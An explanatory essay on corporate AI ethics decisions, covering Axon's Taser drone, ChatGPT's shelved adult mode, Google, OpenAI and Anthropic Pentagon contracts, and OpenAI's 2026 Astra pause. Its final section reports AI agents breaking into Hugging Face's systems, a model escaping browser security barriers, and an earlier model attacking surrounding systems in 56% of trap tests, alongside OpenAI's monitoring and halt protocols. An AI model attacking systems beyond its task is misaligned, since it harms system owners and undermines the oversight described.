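The withdrawal was narrower than some headlines implied. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, by academics who study the technology, noted that the withdrawal applied only to Azure Face and concluded, "Azure may be out, but it's not a slam-dunk." For other systems that claim to infer emotions, Microsoft promised careful analysis, which is a much weaker commitment.

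### Axon's Taser drone

Axon wasn't working on face matching when its ethics board advised against it in 2019, but Rick Smith, the company's chief executive, badly wanted to build a Taser drone. His 2019 book *The End of Killing* describes an imaginary shooting at a daycare centre, in which a small drone drops into the room and police use it to stun the gunman within two seconds of the first shot.

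Axon first asked the board about a more modest plan, Project Ion, in which police would use a Taser-carrying drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board spent more than a year on it, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. Members quickly ruled out uses such as controlling protests and patrolling the border, but they took seriously the argument that the drones could save lives. Former police officers on the board recalled people their departments had shot who might have lived if an officer could have stunned them from a distance. Axon later estimated that a drone could have replaced lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but it didn't share its analysis.

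The opponents worried that officers would use force more often if they could do it from a safe distance, looking at a figure on a screen. They also doubted that safeguards would hold across 18,000 American police agencies that vary widely in quality. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small pilot. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, called the meeting "easily our most fraught ever" and said the board never got a chance to explain its reasons to Smith.

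On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places, linked to live surveillance cameras. Axon's ethics board had never considered this use. Friedman told The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. On 6 June nine of the 12 members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were only advisers, and Axon had rejected their advice before, but this was "more than any of us can abide".

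One of the nine, the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the pilot but objected to the school plan, which she thought Smith had not worked through. Friedman raised the practical problem that gunmen go into rooms and close the doors. He said Axon's answer was to cut holes in all the doors.

Axon paused the project as the resignations became public. Smith said that the announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation" and that the response had given the company a deeper appreciation of the issues (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). He thought it unfortunate that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. In a statement that Government Fleet reproduced, he called the school drone "an idea, not a product" and said "it's a long way off".

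The resignations halted the plan within days, which the board's vote had failed to do. They may not have been the only cause, since public criticism was widespread, but a company that sells to governments would have found it awkward to carry on after losing three-quarters of its ethics board. Still, Axon gave up little, because it had no drone to sell and Smith had expected to need a few years to deliver one.

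The members also gave up their influence over Axon. They credited the board with persuading the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, for example. In September 2022 Axon announced a new advisory council, which The Markup found was led by an Axon executive and had published no reports on the company's website. The old board's reports were no longer on the site.

Axon never cancelled the drone. Smith announced partnerships with drone companies in January 2023, and in July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and the military. That September a spokesperson said the Taser drone was still in research and not yet for sale. In October 2025 Axon's president, Josh Isner, was still describing Taser drones on school roofs, according to TBPN Digest's *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing, the $630M Prepared acquisition* (2025), an unofficial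 summary of an interview. The drones would fly to the attacker by themselves, but police would decide whether to use force.

By then Campus Guardian Angel, a start-up in Austin, Texas, was working on much the same idea. Its drones sit in boxes in school corridors until a teacher presses an alarm. Pilots in Austin then fly them at the attacker, fire pepper balls and, if necessary, ram the person at high speed. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reported that Florida and Georgia had each approved about $550,000 for trials, and that one Florida high school planned to install 39 drones for the 2026–27 school year. By July 2026, at least nine schools in three states were due to get such drones (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

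The start-up's product is only partly a case of Axon's project moving elsewhere. It uses pepper instead of electric shocks and human pilots instead of autonomous flight, and the company's co-founder got the idea from the war in Ukraine, not from Axon's retreat. But the resignations did not keep weaponised drones out of schools. The start-up's drones can't get through a closed door unless someone opens it, and they have never been used in a real shooting.

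### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults starting in December. He presented it as a way to "treat adult users like adults". Staff had no warning. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on wellbeing and AI.

OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the feature again without setting a new date. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said the company still believed in the principle but wanted to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now". Later that month OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional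 attachment before deciding.

At least six things could have caused this, and press reports often run them together.

OpenAI briefed its wellbeing council on ChatGPT's planned erotic mode in January 2026, and all eight members opposed it. They argued that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to use it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". But OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

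OpenAI employees warned that the erotica feature could lead to compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and the loss of real relationships. Some questioned whether it fitted the company's mission to benefit humanity. There are no reports of a petition or of engineers refusing to work on it.

**Age checks.** ChatGPT uses people's behaviour to estimate whether they are over 18. At one point the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate about 12 million could have passed as adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10%, but applies it to all users, which would include adults mistaken for children. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had planned to treat users as minors if it was unsure of their age, and to let adults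 prove otherwise. A more cautious system would let fewer teenagers through but ask more adults for proof of age, which many would dislike giving to a company that stores their erotic chats.

OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found this harder to reverse safely than they expected. When they trained on data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out.

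OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. The week it shelved adult mode, the company told investors that these suits were among the top risks to its business. The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how chatbots affect children.

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors saw no reason to risk OpenAI's reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". OpenAI was cutting back on side projects at the time and announced the closure of Sora, its video app, the same week.

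The order of events suggests that the objections from advisers and staff were not enough on their own to stop the feature. OpenAI knew of them in January, and in early March it was still promising a release. The technical problems explain the delays better, because OpenAI could hardly launch a product for adults while its age check failed so often. But those problems weren't new in late March either. The commercial case seems to have changed by then, as investors pressed OpenAI to focus and the lawsuits made any link between ChatGPT and emotional dependence more expensive. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, which seems right, although it rests on two anonymous sources.

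The objectors probably did help. Investors worry about a company's reputation when they can imagine the headlines, and by mid-March "sexy suicide coach" was a headline. Engineers who measured and reported the age check's failures also gave executives a strong reason to wait. But if both the age check and the filters had worked in December, OpenAI would very likely have launched adult mode before the council met to discuss it.

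OpenAI has not formally cancelled the feature, though The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that it discussed doing so internally. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. Adults who want an erotic chatbot can find one at smaller companies, which attract less scrutiny. The council's worry about dependence applies to those products too, but few of them have nearly as many teenage users as ChatGPT, so keeping the feature out of ChatGPT may have prevented harm even if the adults went elsewhere.

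### Critics who worked for the company

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, was one of the people inside the company who opposed adult mode. She told colleagues that the feature would harm users and that OpenAI's protections for children were too weak, according to Babel. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, before it shelved the feature.

OpenAI and Beiermeister disagree about why she left. The company told her that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. No public evidence settles the matter. The timing is suspicious,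 but an executive who argues against a product can also be the subject of an unrelated complaint. Whatever the reason, colleagues who shared her doubts about adult mode saw its most senior known critic leave.

Google's treatment of two researchers had raised the same problem five years earlier. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades* while at Microsoft, led an AI ethics team at Google with Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for complying and said she would otherwise arrange to leave. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, sides with her on the main point, writing that Google "forced her out". Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying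 she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

The dispute was about a paper, not a launch, so it isn't a case of Google overruling an ethics review. But it began only weeks after Google Cloud's deal committee had unanimously turned down the lending project. Google accepted its reviewers' decision to stay out of a market it had not yet entered, but it would not put its name to its own experts' critical paper on language models, which were already part of its search engine and central to its plans.

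Reviewers on a company's staff vote knowing that they have more to lose than outside advisers do. Members of Axon's ethics board had other careers and could resign publicly while losing only a few thousand dollars a year. An engineer on one of Google's committees who opposes a project the chief executive cares about risks losing a salary and perhaps a work visa.

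## Military use of general AI models, 2025 and 2026

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the promises it had made after the Maven protest not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, co-wrote the announcement. He and his co-author argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. Google would now ask whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms.

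Those are respectable reasons for doing military work, but they don't explain why Google had to drop its fixed limits, because the 2018 principles already allowed much of that work. An engineer who objects to a project can cite a fixed limit without having to win an argument about benefits. Under the new test, executives who want a contract also do most of the weighing.

Early in 2026 Google made two decisions about military AI under the new principles, and they went opposite ways.

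### The drone swarm and the classified contract

The Pentagon offered $100 million in a contest for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google's proposal advanced, but the company withdrew on 11 February 2026, a few weeks after submitting it. Google officially cited a lack of resources. Internal records show that the decision followed an ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

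The official reason is hard to take at face value because Google is rich and presumably knew what resources it had when it applied. A company that wants more Pentagon work also has a motive not to tell the Pentagon that its project failed an ethics review. If Bloomberg had not seen the records, the withdrawal would look like an ordinary business decision, so there may well be other ethics withdrawals that outsiders don't know about. Press reports mention no staff protest against the drone project.

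In April 2026, Google accepted "any lawful use" terms for classified work, which let a government use a model for any purpose the law allows. On 27 April, more than 560 employees published a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. They argued that harmful uses could otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Google signed at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures.

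The outcomes differed partly because the drone contest had a single, obvious purpose that reviewers could assess. With the classified contract, they would have had to assess a general model without ever learning how the military used it. A review process built to judge one product at a time works poorly for such a contract. It isn't known whether an ethics panel considered the contract at all.

But reviewers could have refused because they didn't know how the AI would be used, so the consequences of refusing probably mattered more than their ignorance. Google could leave a voluntary contest without upsetting anyone much. The Pentagon, by contrast, had ordered in January that all its AI contracts include "any lawful use" terms within 180 days. On 27 February, between Google's two decisions, the government had punished Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for refusing those terms.

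### What Google agreed to

Google has not published the contract, so its wording comes from press reports. A Pentagon official did confirm the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner.

Under the contract, Google's AI "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. Experts told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

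Google also accepted that it has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

The clause on safety filters may be the most permissive. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that Google has to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

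Surveillance can be lawful and still do a lot of harm. American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and have an AI model combine it into a detailed picture of someone's life. The danger from weapons is less immediate. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that current language models are too large and slow to run on a drone, and that he or she was more worried about the precedent for future models.

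A Google spokesperson replied that giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". The company said it remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It gave logistics, cybersecurity and translation as examples of its government work. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military, but the DeepMind researcher said the company had never clearly told employees about the contract and that many did not know it existed.

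### What Turner tried first

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes in unusual detail what an employee can try, though it is one man's account and often bitter.

Turner started in January, after federal agents shot and killed two people in Minneapolis and he learned that Google sold cloud services to immigration agencies. He soon turned to the Pentagon negotiations. He doubted that mass protest would work. Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration, and he guessed it would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but might care about a handful of people it couldn't replace. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

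On 26 February Turner criticised the expected deal in a DeepMind discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues responded with heart symbols. He contacted them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 employees had signed a petition asking Dean to act. In March Dean and other Google employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner had recruited eight of the 18 signers from DeepMind.

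He also used vacation days to write a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon's terms. It would have ruled out targeting without human control and untargeted profiling, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body under the chief scientist would have advised on contracts. Executives could have overruled the body, but a yearly report would have told Google's AI staff when they did. To make the plan easier to accept, Turner gave the cloud division two of the body's seven seats and capped delays at ten days.

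Dean met Turner for lunch on 17 March but did not take up the idea of heading the review body. On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the plan. One of them referred him to subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. Senior managers kept telling Turner that Google would never sign an "any lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why it probably would, but did not convince them.

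Turner infers from the final contract that Dean never threatened to resign. That is plausible, but Dean could have made the threat without success. Turner won't discuss what they said at lunch.

Turner also tried the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, perhaps the closest thing AI ethics has to a professional body. At its Paris conference in February, audience members voted almost unanimously, by a show of hands, for a statement defending Anthropic's right to do business. The organisers promised a formal poll of members, and Turner paid $75 to join so that he could vote. He says the poll never took place and the association made no statement. By his account, its reasons included a lack of time and the fact that Anthropic had by then publicly refused the Pentagon's terms.

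Turner's campaign may have had some effect on the Pentagon. In March 2026 The New York Times reported, in a passage he quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because of the 2018 Maven protest, and that the employees' signatures on the court brief had added to their concern. This distrust might have slowed the deal, but the campaign could also have backfired by giving Google a reason to offer generous terms.

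### The resignations

Turner resigned after Google signed the deal, and he published his essay on 15 July. Hassabis had assured employees that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". On his last day, Turner pointed out in the discussion channel that Hassabis had co-written the post that removed the bans. The only other person Turner knew to be leaving over the deal was René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, who said management had "lost its moral compass".

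Dean left Google in August. Turner praised him for honouring his pledge but acknowledged that nothing public connects his departure to the Pentagon. He may have left for other reasons. The news broke minutes after Google said that Hassabis would move from chief executive to chairman of DeepMind, and *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes a division with many other problems.

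Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October. She had joined in 2023 and worked on AI for routing power through electrical grids, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She began to question her role when she learned about Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud and AI services to Israel's government and military. The day after the Pentagon deal became public in April, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that the race to deploy AI agents would "definitely be a net evil".

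Her sick-out withheld her work, but she worked on power grids, so it could hardly have delayed a military contract. Refusing military work is generally difficult when the product is a general-purpose model. An engineer could decline to work on Maven in 2018, but someone who improves Gemini's reasoning in 2026 improves it for the Pentagon as well as for schools, and can only opt out of the military work by leaving. There is no sign that Google changed the contract in response to any of these departures.

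### Anthropic refuses the same terms

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

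According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

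On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei answered that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

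This is the clearest case so far of a company keeping to its own code under serious pressure. The limits existed before the dispute, Anthropic's chief executive defended them in writing, and the company had a strong commercial reason to abandon them. It later gave the courts evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. However, executives made the decision, and there is no record that staff had to push them. Anthropic also could not have enforced the limits technically, because it could not see what the military asked Claude or switch the model off.

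The refusal was also narrower than many admirers supposed. During the negotiations, Anthropic entered the same drone swarm contest that Google left, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). That does not necessarily contradict its policy, since a person could command a swarm and still choose every target. But Anthropic bid for work that Google dropped after an ethics review, then refused terms that Google accepted. The companies seem to have set different limits, so ranking them from more to less ethical is too simple.

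Two courts have since disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also noted that the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

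Then on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Huamani (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, given its record in three similar cases.

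Anthropic kept its models out of uses it objected to, at least under new contracts, but the Pentagon found other suppliers almost immediately. OpenAI reached its own agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon also accepted "any lawful use" terms.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third, against using its models for high-stakes automated decisions. It also accepted use for "all lawful purposes". Critics quickly noticed that the published wording on surveillance seemed to allow analysis of data the government had bought.

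OpenAI employees questioned the deal in public, and some customers cancelled ChatGPT and moved to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. At least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI published new contract language on 2 March, three days after the original announcement, and *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains both versions.

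| Subject | Original text | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of "private information" | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | Included in the ban on deliberate tracking |
| Autonomous weapons | Human control where law or Pentagon policy requires it | No change |

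The Pentagon also assured OpenAI that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The quoted contract language does not include that assurance.

The addition on purchased data is an improvement because it deals with the most obvious form of legal mass surveillance. But the ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, and it opens with "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it permits some surveillance. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original text had "left legitimate questions unanswered" and that the new text addressed them, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*. He added that the public should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

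OpenAI relied more on engineering than on the contract to limit the use of its models in weapons. It would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff involved, and argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. Running the models only in the cloud is a sensible precaution for now, though a remote model could still help choose targets.

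The protest very probably caused the amendment. Nothing else of note changed over that weekend, and OpenAI's staff acknowledged the problem with the text. It is harder to separate the employees' influence from the customers'. Chatbot users can switch to a competitor in minutes, and this time they did so in numbers OpenAI could see. OpenAI also had unusual bargaining power, since the Pentagon had just dropped Anthropic and would have been embarrassed to lose its replacement within a week. The amended language still needed formal signatures when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it on 3 March.

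Later documents raised doubts about OpenAI's control over its safeguards. In September, Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that The Intercept had obtained, through a lawsuit, a contract document in which the Pentagon required a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed agreement did not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon said no current contract with OpenAI includes the phrase. OpenAI's account may be right, but outsiders can't check it without the full contract.

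Google's staff did not even win an amendment. Bullock said OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's had none. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

### The Pentagon's case

Pentagon officials say they do not want to conduct mass domestic surveillance or use fully autonomous weapons, but they object to letting a private company have the final say. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This objection applies at least as strongly to engineers, who are also unelected.

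Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, had a more practical worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to do that in the middle of a battle. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

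The democratic argument is convincing when a supplier takes the contract and then interferes with operations, but much less so when the supplier states its limits in advance. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and nobody in the California case disputed its right to do so. If Thayer is right that companies may decline government business, it is hard to see why declining part of it should make a company a security risk.

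Congress also wrote the surveillance laws before AI could turn scattered purchases of data into profiles of millions of people. On classified work, officials largely decide for themselves what the law permits, and voters can't punish a decision they never hear about. So the fact that a use is "lawful" is weaker evidence than it appears that elected representatives have considered and settled the question, though this doesn't give engineers a right to decide instead.

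Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits were based on how the models behave and fail. A company that has tested a model may know its weaknesses better than a general who wants to use it, and professional codes ask engineers to disclose this kind of knowledge.

The Pentagon would have a better case if all the leading companies refused together, because a few executives might then be able to deny an elected government a technology it could lawfully use. Turner hoped that Google could form such a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Pentagon had enough suppliers.

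### Why Google's staff had less influence than in 2018

About one in twenty Google employees signed the Maven letter, compared with around one in 200 for the 2026 letter, when the workforce was more than twice as large. Google's employees were clearly weaker in 2026, for several possible reasons.

Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened tech workers and made it harder for them to organise. Some also blame automation. Fear of layoffs probably discouraged ordinary engineers from signing, but it is a poor explanation for DeepMind, whose leading researchers could find another job within days. Google would have had a serious problem if many of them had threatened to leave, but hardly any are known to have done so.

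Google's crackdown on internal communication after Maven made organising harder, and some employees did not know about the 2026 letter. But Turner could still post to a DeepMind channel and collect 250 signatures in a day or two. Secrecy about the contract seems to have hindered organising more. In 2018 employees had about three months between discovering Maven and Google's decision, and a renewal date to organise around. In 2026 they had only press reports and their managers' assurances until the weekend before Google signed.

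**Rival suppliers.** Google could point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Hegseth likewise told Anthropic's executives that he had many other vendors. But Microsoft and Amazon were also available in 2018, and Google still gave up Maven. Competition limits what a refusal achieves outside the company more than it limits what employees can make the company do. Competition may matter more now because a company that stays out of classified work risks falling behind in a much larger market.

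Fear of retaliation is the biggest change since 2018, when the Pentagon did little more than complain when Google left. By April 2026, Google's executives had watched the government try to cut a competitor off from every military contractor. Google had large government contracts and was fighting the Justice Department in antitrust cases. Turner suspects that fear of the administration also explains why so many prominent researchers kept quiet.

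Fear does not fully explain Google's decisions, though. Google dropped its weapons pledge a year before Hegseth made any threats, and by February 2026 it had reportedly accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work. OpenAI faced the same administration and got firmer language on surveillance than Google's "should not". The threat may explain why Google did not refuse outright, but it does not explain why Google accepted the weaker wording.

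The attitude of Google's leaders probably matters at least as much as any of these. In 2018 they had hoped to keep Maven quiet and were embarrassed when it was exposed. By 2026 they were willing to defend military work openly, so a letter threatening Google's reputation put less pressure on them. OpenAI's leaders also defended their deal, but they were losing customers as well as facing complaints from staff. Google's contract drew much less public attention, and there was no comparable rush to abandon Gemini.

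Retaliation could become a stronger deterrent if the September ruling stands. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. An employee who asks a company to refuse a Pentagon demand may then be asking it to risk much more than the contract.

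## OpenAI's paused training and cancelled model, 2026

When Google deleted its weapons pledge in 2025, its engineers lost a fixed limit they could hold their employer to. Frontier labs still set fixed limits in their safety frameworks, but these mostly concern what a model can do, not who buys it. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra after tests suggested it had reached one of these limits. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had performed worse on safety than the model before it.

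These are among the best examples of a company's own researchers holding back a major AI model. But OpenAI released Astra within four weeks, and the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would have annoyed paying customers as well as worrying safety researchers.

### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it might do serious damage before it is released.

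A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can, without human help, find unknown security flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified strong enough safeguards and security standards.

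An engineer's finding becomes a decision in four steps:

1. Researchers run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that they don't mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. They decide in advance which scores would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold.

2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. It weighs all the evidence and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for deeper testing.

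3. If the model has crossed it, the group reviews a second report on how the model could cause severe harm and how well the safeguards work. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

4. The group makes a recommendation to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, who makes the final decision. The board can reverse it.

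People at OpenAI have agreed beforehand what a bad result means and who has to respond, whereas no rule obliged the BART engineers' managers to act on a warning. Other companies have rules similar to OpenAI's, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

The process still gives executives a lot of discretion. They appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without waiting for its advice. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and report suspected violations, but they have no vote.

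### The Astra delay

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, thought this might be the first time a leading lab had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

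In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in, rather than Astra's test results, seems to have prompted the best-known part of the slowdown, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well). OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and gave both the break-in and Astra as reasons for slowing down. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, places the pause directly after the break-in.

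| What OpenAI held back | Main purpose | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Secure its research systems and extend monitoring | Smaller-scale work resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Test behaviour and safeguards on smaller runs first | Restarted on 28 August |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | Contain a model that might be Critical | Many jobs were still paused on 18 August |
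| Astra's release | Strengthen and test its protections | Released on 3 September |

On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI gave no dollar figure for the cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that running a model with the new monitoring takes roughly 20% more computing power. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release was delayed by "a certain number of weeks", first because of the pause after the break-in and then because OpenAI took extra time over safety.

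If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas engineers at BART had to convince managers that something was wrong.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. In one test the model built an attack that took over a well-protected browser, escaped the browser's security barriers and ran commands on the computer running it. In another, which used 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found two previously unknown ones.

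OpenAI announced at the same time that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Its researchers had built a test based on the July break-in, with traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber capabilities.

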